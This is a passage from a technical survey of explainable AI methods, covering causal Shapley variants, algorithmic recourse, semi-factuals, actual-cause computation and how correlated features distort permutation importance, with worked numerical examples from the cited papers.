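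If feature 2 causes feature 1, the method must reveal feature 2 first. Feature 2 then gets a score of 1.8, and feature 1 gets the remaining 0.2. If a hidden cause drives both, the method can reveal either feature first, so it uses the ordinary conditional scores. Feature 2 then gets 0.9, even though changing it would not affect feature 1. Heskes and colleagues consider this a mistake, and it is one if the scores are meant to describe causes.

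This method has the advantage of needing only a rough causal ordering. For a network that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues revealed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional sampling but the largest asymmetric score. The network relies on features such as marital status, occupation and working hours, and sex predicts all of these.

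The reverse order can serve as a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which women more often apply to the more competitive department, and assumed that department is a legitimate reason for different admission rates. In one dataset, 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted, and department choice accounted for the whole gap. In another, the figures were 64% and 36%, and men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Revealing department before gender measures what gender adds once department is known. Gender's score was about zero in the first dataset and clearly positive in the second. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases, since every feature had a nonzero score in both.

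In time series, the order of the features is known for certain. Frye and colleagues studied a network that detected epileptic seizures from 178 measurements of brain activity taken over one second. When they calculated asymmetric scores by revealing the measurements in order, the scores fell about a hundredfold after the first 25. They also trained separate networks on only the first part of each recording, and their accuracy closely matched the running total of the asymmetric scores. This is good evidence that the scores measure how much information each new measurement adds to the earlier ones, but it doesn't show that they measure causal effects.

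Asymmetric scores are also sensitive to errors in the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. If the features are independent and the output is 1, each feature gets a score of 1/4. If the analyst then adds an arrow from feature 1 to feature 2 that has no actual effect, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, because feature 1 must now come first and knowing its value alone does not change the expected output. Causal scores stay the same. Frye and colleagues accept that wrong causal information cancels the benefit of their method, and they advise having an expert check that information first.

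### When breakfast seems to protect against diabetes

Conditional scores can mislead even when every probability is correct and the question is about the real outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who is having a blood glucose test for diabetes and ignores the doctor's request to skip breakfast. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. What a patient ate that morning has no connection with whether the patient has diabetes.

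Once we know the glucose reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. On these assumptions, a patient with a reading of 130 has an 18% probability of diabetes. If we learn that the patient ate 80 units of carbohydrate, the probability drops to 1%, because breakfast accounts for much of the high reading. If the patient ate only 20, it rises to 99%.

Glucose is a collider here because two arrows in the causal graph point into it, one from breakfast and one from diabetes. Conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes even if they are unrelated, which is called collider bias. Breakfast is a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to diabetes on its own, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

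For the patient who ate 80, the conditional Shapley value of carbohydrates is −8.3 percentage points, the average over two orderings. If carbohydrates come first, they contribute nothing, because carbohydrate intake alone does not predict diabetes. If they come second, they lower the probability from 17.7% to 1.1%. The value describes the evidence correctly, and a doctor who has the reading should ask about breakfast. But someone looking for risk factors could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

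### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe remove this effect by treating the feature they are scoring differently from the features already revealed, which they call its context. They observe the feature but intervene on the context:

$$\phi^{cc}_i = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_R \Big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_i, do(x_{S^R})] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x_{S^R})]\Big).$$

As before, $R$ runs over the orders and $S^R$ is the set of features revealed before feature $i$. "cc" stands for "causal context".

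To score carbohydrates in the context of glucose, we intervene to set the glucose reading to 130. This replaces the reading's equation, so we can no longer infer anything about breakfast or diabetes from it. The probability of diabetes then stays at 15% when we learn what the patient ate, so carbohydrates score zero in both orders.

Glucose in the context of carbohydrates works differently because nothing in the example causes the breakfast, so setting the breakfast is equivalent to observing it. With a breakfast of 80, a glucose reading of 130 lowers the probability from 15% to 1.1%, a drop of 13.9 points. Without any context, the same reading raises it by 2.7 points. The average of the two changes is −5.6 points, the same as glucose's conditional score. Only the reading gets a score here, although breakfast still affects how we interpret it.

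Martin and Haufe prove that, in general, a feature's score is zero in every context if the causal graph has no open path between the feature and the outcome, meaning no route along which an association could arise. Conditioning on a collider can open a path, but intervening on it can't, because intervening removes the arrows that point into it. They also prove that the new terms equal the old ones if the outcome affects none of the features and no other variable affects both the features and the outcome. The method therefore matters most when a model predicts a cause from its effects, as medical tests do.

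Scoring each feature alone would be a simpler way to avoid collider bias, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. For example, in the model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, each feature would score zero, although together they determine the output.

Collider bias can also affect the admissions test of Frye and colleagues. Suppose applicants' choice of department depended on both gender and some unrecorded ability that helps with admission. Department would then be a collider, so gender would be associated with ability among applicants to the same department. The score for gender could therefore be nonzero without any discrimination.

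### Tests on simulated and real data

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and an outcome. In each, they estimated the weight of one feature in predicting the outcome, first alone and then with a second feature as context. When the second feature was mainly a collider between the first and the outcome, observing it usually changed the weight a great deal, while intervening on it left the weight almost unchanged, as we would expect from the proof. They recovered the causal graph from the data instead of giving it to the method, which was possible because they chose linear equations and non-normal noise.

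Their second simulation is more realistic. The patient has now fasted, and the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). In the simulation, a higher BMI raises the risk of diabetes and also directly raises both sugar measurements. Conditional Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, because it is an alternative to diabetes as an explanation for a given sugar reading. The cc-Shapley values showed it raising the risk. Neither sugar measurement affects BMI or diabetes, so intervening on them leaves BMI's score the same as if it were scored alone.

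The real data were measurements of eight proteins in cells, for which earlier experiments had produced a causal graph. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. Considered alone, higher levels of another protein, PKC, went with slightly higher levels of PKA. PKC's conditional scores were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This is limited evidence for cc-Shapley, because the correct scores are unknown and agreement with the single-feature result is partly built into the method. The scores also come from cases drawn from a causal model that Martin and Haufe fitted to the measurements, rather than from the original cells.

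The method needs the causal graph and assumes that there are no hidden common causes. In its basic form, it fits two predictive models for each feature in each context, and the number of contexts doubles with each added feature. The scores also no longer sum to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the breakfast patient, the probability is 13.9 points below the average, but the cc-Shapley values total only −5.6. Martin and Haufe accept this because ordinary Shapley values add up by treating all features equally, and that equal treatment also allows the bias.

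### Explaining the prediction or the outcome

Heskes and colleagues explain a model's output, whereas Martin and Haufe explain the real outcome. The difference is easy to miss because it disappears under conditional sampling when the model has learned the true probabilities.

Intervening to set the glucose reading to 130 changes the model's output, because the reading is one of its inputs, but it doesn't give anyone diabetes. The table shows each method's scores, in percentage points, for the patient with a breakfast of 80 and a reading of 130, assuming the model has learned the true probabilities.

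| Method | What it explains | Carbohydrates | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | output or outcome | −8.3 | −5.6 |
| Asymmetric | output or outcome | 0 | −13.9 |
| Causal | output | −18.5 | +4.5 |
| do-Shapley | outcome | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | outcome | 0 | −5.6 |

do-Shapley values use the same kind of value function as causal Shapley values but can put the real outcome in place of the model's output. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) applies them both to models and to natural processes that nobody can query. For diabetes as the outcome, both scores are zero, because neither the breakfast nor the reading causes the disease. That is the right answer for someone who wants to prevent diabetes, but it is useless to someone who wants to know which measurements help to detect it.

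Martin and Haufe count the negative causal score for carbohydrates as false. It is false as a statement about diabetes but correct about the model, because a larger carbohydrate entry lowers the output if the glucose entry stays at 130. Anyone debugging the model would want to know that, and the cc-Shapley value of zero would hide it. The formula for cc-Shapley values doesn't depend on any particular model, so a good model and a badly flawed one would get the same scores. Martin and Haufe point out that one could add the model's output to the causal graph and treat it as the outcome, but they prefer to leave the model out and study the process behind the data.

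Janzing and colleagues would object to the causal scores because they think a feature that the model ignores should get no credit for the output, whatever it affects in the world.

Heskes and colleagues reply that marginal scores can only show direct effects. A genetic marker might strongly affect a patient's predicted risk only through other features that the model uses, and its marginal score would then be zero. They say this differs from how people usually assign causes. Their split into direct and indirect effects partly answers the objection, since it shows that the model makes no direct use of feature 2. But the direct effect, like the model effect, can understate how much the model relies on feature 1, so an auditor who wants to know what the model uses still needs the marginal scores.

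Frye and colleagues instead treat the two approaches as answering different questions. They agree that ordinary Shapley values are enough to explain how a model turns inputs into an output, and offer their own scores for explaining causal structure in the data.

Adding a causal graph to an attribution method doesn't guarantee that the method credits only causes of the predicted variable. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, consider a chain in which $X$ causes $M$ and $M$ causes $Y$. Suppose a model predicts $X$ from $M$ and $Y$. Because $M$ contains all the useful information, an ideal model ignores $Y$. Causal Shapley values correctly give $Y$ no credit, unlike conditional Shapley values, but both methods credit $M$. That credit is correct as a description of the model's output, even though $M$ is an effect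 of $X$ and not a cause.

Urbaniak and colleagues also distinguish explaining a prediction from assigning responsibility for what actually happened. In their example, a bank usually checks only men's credit and rejects everyone else. It turns down a woman with bad credit. Conditional and causal Shapley values agree here because neither feature affects the other. Both assign more responsibility to her credit (0.174) than to her gender (0.107). Urbaniak and colleagues think gender should score higher, since the bank most likely never checked her credit. Their method gives 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit by sometimes holding fixed whether she had failed a credit check.

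That ranking is open to dispute. In Urbaniak and colleagues' model, good credit would have raised her chance of a loan from 0% to 18%, while being a man with the same bad credit would have raised it only to 4.5%. Someone advising her on her next application would care more about those two numbers, but a court deciding why the bank rejected her might accept the ranking.

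## Using a causal model to decide which changes go together

A rejected applicant who asks what to do next is asking what to change in her life, and such changes usually have side effects. Side effects also matter for "even if" statements. Whether an approved applicant would still get a loan on a lower income depends on whether her savings would shrink too.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 60, in thousands of euros. A person's savings equal half their income plus a personal amount, which is larger for thriftier people. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 30 therefore has a personal amount of 10, and her total of 70 gets her the loan. How far could her income fall before the lender refused her?

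If her savings stayed at 30, her income could fall to 30 and she would still get the loan. If her savings followed her income, her total would be 1.5 times her income plus 10, so she would need an income of at least about 33.3 to reach 60. The statement "even if your income were 31, you would still get the loan" is therefore true on the first assumption and false on the second. The table adds a third way to fill in her savings, which assumes that the personal amount averages zero at every level of income.

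| If her income were 31, her savings would | Savings | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay as they are | 30 | 61 | approve |
| follow her income | 25.5 | 56.5 | refuse |
| match the average for people who earn 31 | 15.5 | 46.5 | refuse |

A box allows the first row. Conditional sampling corresponds to the third row, which replaces her with typical people with that income, who are less thrifty than she is. Only the second row keeps her personal amount and lets her savings adjust.

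The second row is right only if income affects savings. Suppose instead that the two are correlated only because wealthy parents help their children find well-paid jobs and build up savings. A pay cut would then leave her savings at 30, and the first row would be correct. The lender's records could look the same in either case.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) points out that counterfactual explanations implicitly assume "other things being equal". The phrase is ambiguous here because the first row holds her savings equal and the second holds her thrift equal. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, semi-factuals have no universally accepted formal definition, so we can't use a definition to decide which to hold equal either.

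### Advice as an intervention

Recourse is advice on what to change in order to get a different decision. The usual method finds the most similar profile that the model would approve and tells the person to match it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this gives people a destination without a route. They treat advice as an intervention and calculate its result in three steps, which come from Pearl. For the pay cut to 31, the steps are:

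1. Infer the person's noise terms from her record. Her personal amount is 30 − 20 = 10.
2. Replace the equation of the feature that changes, so that income is now 31.
3. Recompute the other features with the same noise terms. Her savings are 15.5 + 10 = 25.5.

When the noise is simply added on, as it is here, there is a shortcut for any feature $i$ that the person does not change directly:

$$x'_i = x_i + f_i(\text{new values of its causes}) - f_i(\text{old values of its causes}).$$

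Changing one feature can also change others, which can make advice easier to follow. In one of Karimi and colleagues' examples, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The usual method would recommend either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also lifts the balance to $28,000, which is just enough. Relative to how much each feature varies, the raise is about half as large a change as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

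Advice can also fail when changing one feature changes others. A farming team might learn that its rice would grow better at a higher altitude, but moving the paddy uphill also lowers the temperature, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that people who make the changes needed to match the nearest approved profile will generally reach it only if those changes affect no other feature. Otherwise they would have to hold the affected features in place, which may be difficult or impossible.

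They instead search for the set of interventions that changes the decision with the least effort. They tried this on German credit data with a causal model of gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the usual method recommended waiting until he was 38. Theirs recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 rejected people, following the usual advice took on average 39% more effort than following theirs for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree.

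The causal method's advice could not require more effort than the usual method's, because its search can also choose any actions the usual method recommends. How much less effort it requires depends on an assumed causal graph and on equations fitted by linear regression. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. Even if the advice changes the decision, the person may not have become more likely to repay.

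An intervention can change a feature while its causes continue to affect it. Someone who borrows from relatives to raise their bank balance will presumably keep saving from their salary, so the loan adds to the balance without replacing its equation. Similarly, a dose of insulin adds to the insulin in the body, which the body continues to regulate. Karimi and colleagues allow interventions that add to a feature's equation and interventions that replace it, and the analyst has to choose between them for each feature. They also separate features that people can change directly from those, like a credit score, that change only through their causes.

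### Counterfactuals that fit their causes

In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) apply the causal model to the altered profile instead of the action. Their example is a counterfactual that gives someone a master's degree but leaves their age unchanged. The change is infeasible because a degree takes years, but the new profile is plausible because many people of that age have a master's degree. They conclude that statistical constraints alone cannot make a counterfactual feasible.

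Their remedy changes how the search measures distance. A standard search penalizes every feature for moving away from its original value. Theirs does this only for features without known causes. For any other feature $v$, the penalty is

$$\text{dist}\big(x'_v,\ \mathbb{E}[X_v \mid x'_{\text{causes of } v}]\big),$$

the distance between its new value and the value that the new values of its causes predict. When the equations are unknown, the user can supply simpler constraints, for example that age never falls and that more education requires a higher age. (Studying doesn't make people older, of course. Both take time, and an arrow from education to age is a convenient way to record that.) Another version learns from people who label examples as feasible or infeasible. With 100 labels, nearly 80% of its counterfactuals obeyed the rule that age cannot fall.

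Mahajan and colleagues tested these methods on census data, selecting people so that higher age went with lower income. A rival method that keeps counterfactuals close to the observed data satisfied the age and education constraints only about 40% of the time, and all of their methods did better. The test shows that a plausible counterfactual can be infeasible, but because the selection created the conflict between what was common in the data and what was feasible, it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary data.

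The penalty also ignores the person's noise terms. In the earlier example, average savings at an income of 40 are 20, so the applicant with savings of 30 incurs a penalty before any change. The search would tend to move her savings towards the average even if her income stayed the same, whereas the three-step calculation would leave them at 30.

There is also disagreement about whether the feature that changes first should stay consistent with its own causes. Mahajan and colleagues say it should. In their example, income affects rent and rent affects savings, and a counterfactual must not raise the rent above the person's income. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) replies that this reduces the question to one about association, and argues that the changed feature should be cut off from its causes while the other features keep theirs. The reply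 is right about what would happen if somebody set the rent from outside. But for advice, it also matters whether anyone could do so, and a tenant can't pay more than they have. Karimi and colleagues handle this with a separate list of feasible actions, which seems cleaner than building feasibility into the distance.

### Actual causes

So far the question has been what would happen after a change. One can also ask what caused the decision that the model did make. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition for such questions, which Halpern later modified. In the modified version, a set of features $X$ with values $x$ is an actual cause of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

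- The person really has these values, and the model really makes this prediction.
- There are other values $x'$ for these features, and a possibly empty set $W$ of other features, such that the prediction changes under $do(X = x', W = w)$, where $w$ are the actual values of $W$.
- No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Any feature outside $X$ and $W$ follows its equation. The set $W$, called the contingency, keeps side effects from hiding the influence of $X$.

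*Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) calls variables causally independent if setting some of them never changes the others. The contingency is then unnecessary, because features that nobody sets keep their actual values without it. An actual cause is therefore a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction, which is also the definition of a contrastive explanation. Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove this equivalence in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, and likewise prove that abductive explanations correspond to a causal notion of sufficiency. They describe causal independence as the de facto assumption of all black-box explanation tools.

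The logical explanations are therefore already causal, but in a causal model with no arrows between the features, and adding rules does not add arrows. In the census example, the rules meant that the separated man's marital status alone was no longer a valid "why not" explanation, because rules can only forbid his old relationship, not supply a new one. It would be valid again in a causal model where marrying makes a man a husband, because the causal equation would change his relationship along with his marital status.

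### Finding every cause when features affect each other

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, put the arrows back. They take a trained network and a causal model of its inputs, in which every feature is a yes/no variable, and find all the minimal actual causes of a prediction. Their main example is a network that scores the risk of default from five features. Two of these, high income and having a guarantor, have no causes in the model. The others follow these equations:

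- High expenses = High income
- Negative cashflow = High expenses and not High income
- Unsecured exposure = Negative cashflow and no Guarantor

Each equation also has a noise term that reverses its result for some people. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and a negative cashflow, with no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network gives a risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high.

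High expenses are a cause on their own, since removing them lowers the score to 0.41. Negative cashflow is a cause only under the contingency that unsecured exposure is held at "no". In that case, removing negative cashflow lowers the score below 0.5. Otherwise, removing negative cashflow also switches on unsecured exposure, and the score stays at or above 0.5.

It is odd that a better cashflow would create unsecured exposure. The equation predicts unsecured exposure for this applicant, who has none, so the noise term must have reversed the result, and it still does so after the intervention. A more natural reading is that something else protects the applicant, in which case a better cashflow would do no harm. The applicant's record fits both readings, so the contingency depends on how Strobel and colleagues chose to represent exceptions.

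The arrows change the explanation for a second applicant, who has no high income but has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. The network again predicts a high risk. With the arrows, the lack of a high income is a cause on its own, because a high income would also remove the high expenses here. Without them, no single feature is enough, and the minimal causes are three pairs: income with expenses, income with exposure, and expenses with exposure. Of these, only expenses with exposure is also a minimal cause in the model with arrows.

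Finding all the causes among $n$ features can mean searching up to $3^n$ combinations, because each feature can belong to the cause, belong to the contingency or follow its equation. To avoid checking each combination separately, Strobel and colleagues fix a candidate cause at its opposite value and leave the other features undecided between their actual values and the values from their equations. Each undecided feature gets an interval, such as 0 to 1. To pass intervals through the equations, the program replaces logical operations with arithmetic that gives the same results on zeros and ones. For example, "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a + b - ab$. The program then passes the intervals through the network layer by layer to get bounds on the score.

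If both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold, the program can settle every combination at once. Otherwise it picks an undecided feature and examines its two options separately. When it tests whether high income alone caused the first applicant's rating, the initial bounds are 0.08 and 1.00, which lie on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold. After it splits on cashflow and then on expenses, the score stays at or above 0.5 in all four cases, so income is not a cause on its own. The program tries small candidates first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, so the results are minimal.

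With a limit of three minutes per prediction, the new program completed every test with up to 28 features (about 23 trillion combinations). Checking combinations one at a time stopped working above 20 features. At 34 features, the new program also ran out of time on every test.

### What the independence assumption gets wrong

Strobel and colleagues then deleted all the arrows between features and repeated the search on 111 test cases with randomly generated causal models. When the search assumed the features were independent, it produced 59% more causes, which were 20% larger on average, and recovered only 33% of the true minimal causes.

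Most of the extra causes were redundant rather than false. When the team checked them against the original causal models, 74.3% changed the prediction but included more features than necessary, as the pair of income and expenses does for the second applicant. Another 20.7% matched a true minimal cause exactly, and 5.0% were spurious, meaning that the change would not have altered the prediction once its side effects were included. These shares depend on how the researchers generated the models, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice.

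The second test used a real program, the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households buy food. Officials re-investigate a small sample of cases for errors, and Strobel and colleagues trained a network to predict which cases contained errors. Ten of the network's 20 yes/no input features came from the household's record, and federal rules determine the other ten from these. For example, a household passes the gross income test if its gross income is low enough or it has an elderly or disabled member.

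The network flagged households with 11 distinct profiles. Assuming independence raised the median number of causes per profile from 23 to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found under that assumption, 14.9% were spurious under the causal model and 14.8% matched a true minimal cause. The network was weak: its accuracy was 62.8%, and always guessing the more common answer would have given 60.3%. The comparison is about the causes of the network's output, so low accuracy does not undermine it, but a different network could give different percentages.

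The food-assistance case is persuasive because its arrows come from written rules, which leave little doubt about their direction. The causal model still omits deductions, state waivers and special households. In most applications there are no such rules, and the analyst would have to supply the whole model. The method also needs yes/no features, because continuous features would allow infinitely many changes and listing every minimal cause would no longer be a finite search.

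A causal model does not remove impossible inputs either. The definition of an actual cause allows interventions on any feature, including the ten that follow from the rules. The program can therefore name "eligible" as a cause and test the network on a household that meets every condition for eligibility but is marked ineligible. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that no caseworker could change that feature alone, and note that the user can restrict which features may appear in a cause. A contingency can also produce impossible inputs, because it holds some features fixed while their causes change.

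### What a causal explanation region would be

A list of causes doesn't tell an applicant how far each feature could move. For that she needs a region, and the three-step calculation suggests how to define one. Keep her noise terms $u$ fixed, choose the features she might act on, and give each a range. If $A$ is this box of possible actions and $F_u(a)$ is her record after action $a$, the region is

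$$R = \{F_u(a) : a \in A\},$$

and the prediction must be the same for every record in it.

If only the applicant's income can change directly, her region is a line. It starts at an income of 33.3 and savings of 26.7, and each extra unit of income raises her savings by 0.5. If a gift or an unexpected bill could also move her savings by up to 4 either way, the line widens into a slanted strip. The region is a box if the features she acts on don't affect each other or anything else, or if she sets every feature directly, which overrides all the equations.

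Whether the explanation is correct can depend on the slant. Suppose a second lender approves anyone whose savings are at least half their income. The applicant's savings exceed half her income by her personal amount, plus or minus the gift or bill, which comes to between 6 and 14 at any income. She would therefore get the loan at any income from 20 to 100. The smallest ordinary box around those records also contains an income of 100 with savings of 16, which this lender would refuse.

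An ordinary box can also mislead her even when it is correct. For the first lender, the box with income from 31 to 40 and savings from 29 to 30 has 100% precision, because the lowest total in it is 60. But if she took a pay cut to 31, her savings would fall to 25.5, so she would be outside the box and lose the loan. The box only covers pay cuts after which she brings her savings back up to at least 29. The boxes of Dandl and colleagues describe the model, so this is not a defect in them, but it is a reason not to read them as statements about what would happen to her.

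Given a causal model, building such a region looks fairly easy. Box searches that need only a model's outputs could treat the causal equations and the model as one function, $f(F_u(a))$, and look for the largest box of actions on which its output stays the same. The reader would still get a list of ranges, and the equations would account for the slant. Bounds like those of Strobel and colleagues could then prove that the box is correct, though intervals don't preserve the slant. For the second lender, for example, incomes from 20 to 100 and savings from 16 to 64 seem able to fail the test, but dividing the income range into seven equal slices is enough to prove that they never do.

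Such a region would also have drawbacks. Hardly any real applicant lies exactly on a line, so the share of the data inside a region would no longer be a useful measure of its size. The ranges would also no longer show which features the model uses. If a lender looked only at savings and required 20, the applicant's region would still limit her income to at least 20, because a lower income would reduce her savings below the threshold.

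A brief search for methods published since 2023 found none that builds a region of this kind. Chen and colleagues' 2026 method doesn't qualify because it tests a region by drawing complete records from inside and outside it, so a change to one feature never carries over to another. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) uses a region of people instead of actions, requiring a single recommended action to work for everyone in a set of plausible individuals around the applicant.

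The closest match is *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, in which Kenny and Huang (2023) offer what they call the first causal formalization of semi-factuals. They look for changes that would benefit people the model has approved without losing them the approval, such as a smaller down payment or shorter working hours. They measure the benefit after including each change's side effects on other features. On census data, including side effects raised the average benefit from 0.055 to 0.063. This is unsurprising because they measure benefit as the distance a person's record moves, and side effects move more features.

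Kenny and Huang's method also defines the set of all records that a person could reach through the causal model within a fixed distance. This set is nearly a causal explanation region, except that it is limited by a distance rather than by a range for each action. But they use it only to check, by sampling, that the approval would still hold after small further changes. The applicant receives a few separate suggestions and never sees the set.

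## Whether impossible inputs distort what an explanation reports

People who want to restrict explanations to realistic inputs usually argue that a model's behavior on other inputs is arbitrary, so an explanation that averages over it is partly noise. People who change features independently reply that this behavior is as real as any other property of the model.

Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal chance, and a model has learned to return 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The training data contain no other inputs, so they don't determine what the model returns at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Call those two outputs $a$ and $b$. To explain the prediction at (1, 1), marginal sampling uses

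$$v(\emptyset) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad v(\{1\}) = \tfrac{1+a}{2}, \quad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac{1+b}{2}, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1,$$

and the Shapley values come out as

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{a-b}{4}.$$

Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from the impossible inputs. The table compares four models that agree on every input that can occur.

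| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Marginal scores | Largest box around (1, 1) with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | feature 1 fixed, feature 2 free |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | feature 1 free, feature 2 fixed |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | both fixed |
| $10x_1 - 10x_2 + x_1x_2$ | 10 | −10 | 5.25, −4.75 | both fixed |

Conditional sampling would give 0.25 to each feature in all four models. In the last row, the scores are about ten times the amount they are supposed to explain, which is the 0.5 difference between the prediction and the average. A fully precise box must also exclude any wrong output in an empty corner, however wrong that output is.

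A fixed model's outputs at impossible inputs are facts about that model, not noise in the ordinary sense. The fourth model does return 10 at (1, 0), and an engineer would want to know that. The outputs are arbitrary only in the sense that the data did not determine them, so something else must have, such as the type of model or the random numbers used in training. How much this matters in practice depends on how real models extrapolate to inputs the data does not cover.

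### Shuffling correlated features

The best-known evidence concerns permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column among the records and measures how much the model's error rises. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested what such inputs do to the measure by generating data from a known equation:

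$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \epsilon.$$

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise $\epsilon$ had a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features were independent except the first two, which in some runs had a correlation parameter of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 records at a time, and ranked the features from 1 (least important) to 10. Since the first five features have equal coefficients, each should have an average rank of 6, and feature 9 should have rank 9.

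With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the right order. With correlated features, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9.

In a second version, they lowered the coefficients of features 1 and 2 to 0.8, so that the correct average rank was 4, and varied both the correlation and the amount of data. In small samples, even modest correlations made the pair look more important than features with a coefficient of 1. More data removed this error at low correlations but only reduced it at high correlations, where the average rank never fell below 5.

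To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on two correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome. Among the real records, the forests mostly ignored feature 2. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, their predictions depended on both. A decision tree has no records there, so it extends a region from the nearest data, along feature 1 in some trees and feature 2 in others. Shuffling a feature moves many records into these corners, where the prediction changes even if that feature is irrelevant. Importance scores also rose for neural networks, but for a different reason. Networks trained in the same way disagreed with one another much more in the corners than among the data.

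Linear models escape because their coefficients apply everywhere. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance of feature $j$ is

$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)^2,$$

which doesn't depend on how the features are correlated. It takes both correlated features and a flexible model to produce the error. (The linear models also had the advantage that the true equation was linear. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship would extrapolate badly too, though its importance scores would still describe the line correctly.)

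Someone who wants to explain the forest can accept all these results, because the forest does respond to feature 2 in the corners and shuffling correctly detects that. Hooker and Mentch compare the rankings with the equation that generated the data, so they show that the rankings are unfaithful to the data, not to the model. But an auditor can't tell from a single importance score whether the forest uses feature 2 for real people or only in the corners, and the right response would differ between the two cases.

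### What the alternatives measure

Hooker and Mentch recommend either sampling the feature conditionally on the others or retraining the model without its information. These methods agreed on the order of the features across all three kinds of model, but they made correlated features look less important than their coefficients suggest. If two normal features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance of one remains once the other is known, and its importance in a linear model shrinks by the same factor. A feature with a coefficient of 1 would then score lower than an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5, because 0.19 is less than 0.5², or 0.25. The smaller score correctly measures what the feature adds to the others, but someone who reads it as the size of the feature's effect will underestimate that effect.

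This complicates their real-world example, which predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Extrapolation may have inflated the first result, or other columns, such as the season, may have replaced temperature in the second. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the equation that generated the data is unknown.

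*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism and extends it to SHAP and to several methods meant to avoid the problem. One such method predicts a feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. In an example with two features at a correlation of 0.95, this still put some points outside the possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues fix this by converting every feature to a normal scale before the shuffle and converting back afterward. They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the features, meaning that all the dependence is of the kind found in a multivariate normal distribution. They test the method on Hooker and Mentch's equation, where the assumption holds because the correlated features were generated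 from a Gaussian copula. Real data may not satisfy it. For example, a Gaussian copula is a poor fit for a rule like "only women can be pregnant".

Another of their measures moves a feature in each record only between the two ends of a narrow interval around its current value. It needs no model of the features' distribution but covers only small changes. Hooker and Mentch raise a related objection to methods that evaluate the model only near each record. If a model's output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold far from all the data, these methods will give that feature little importance.

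### Removing words from a sentence

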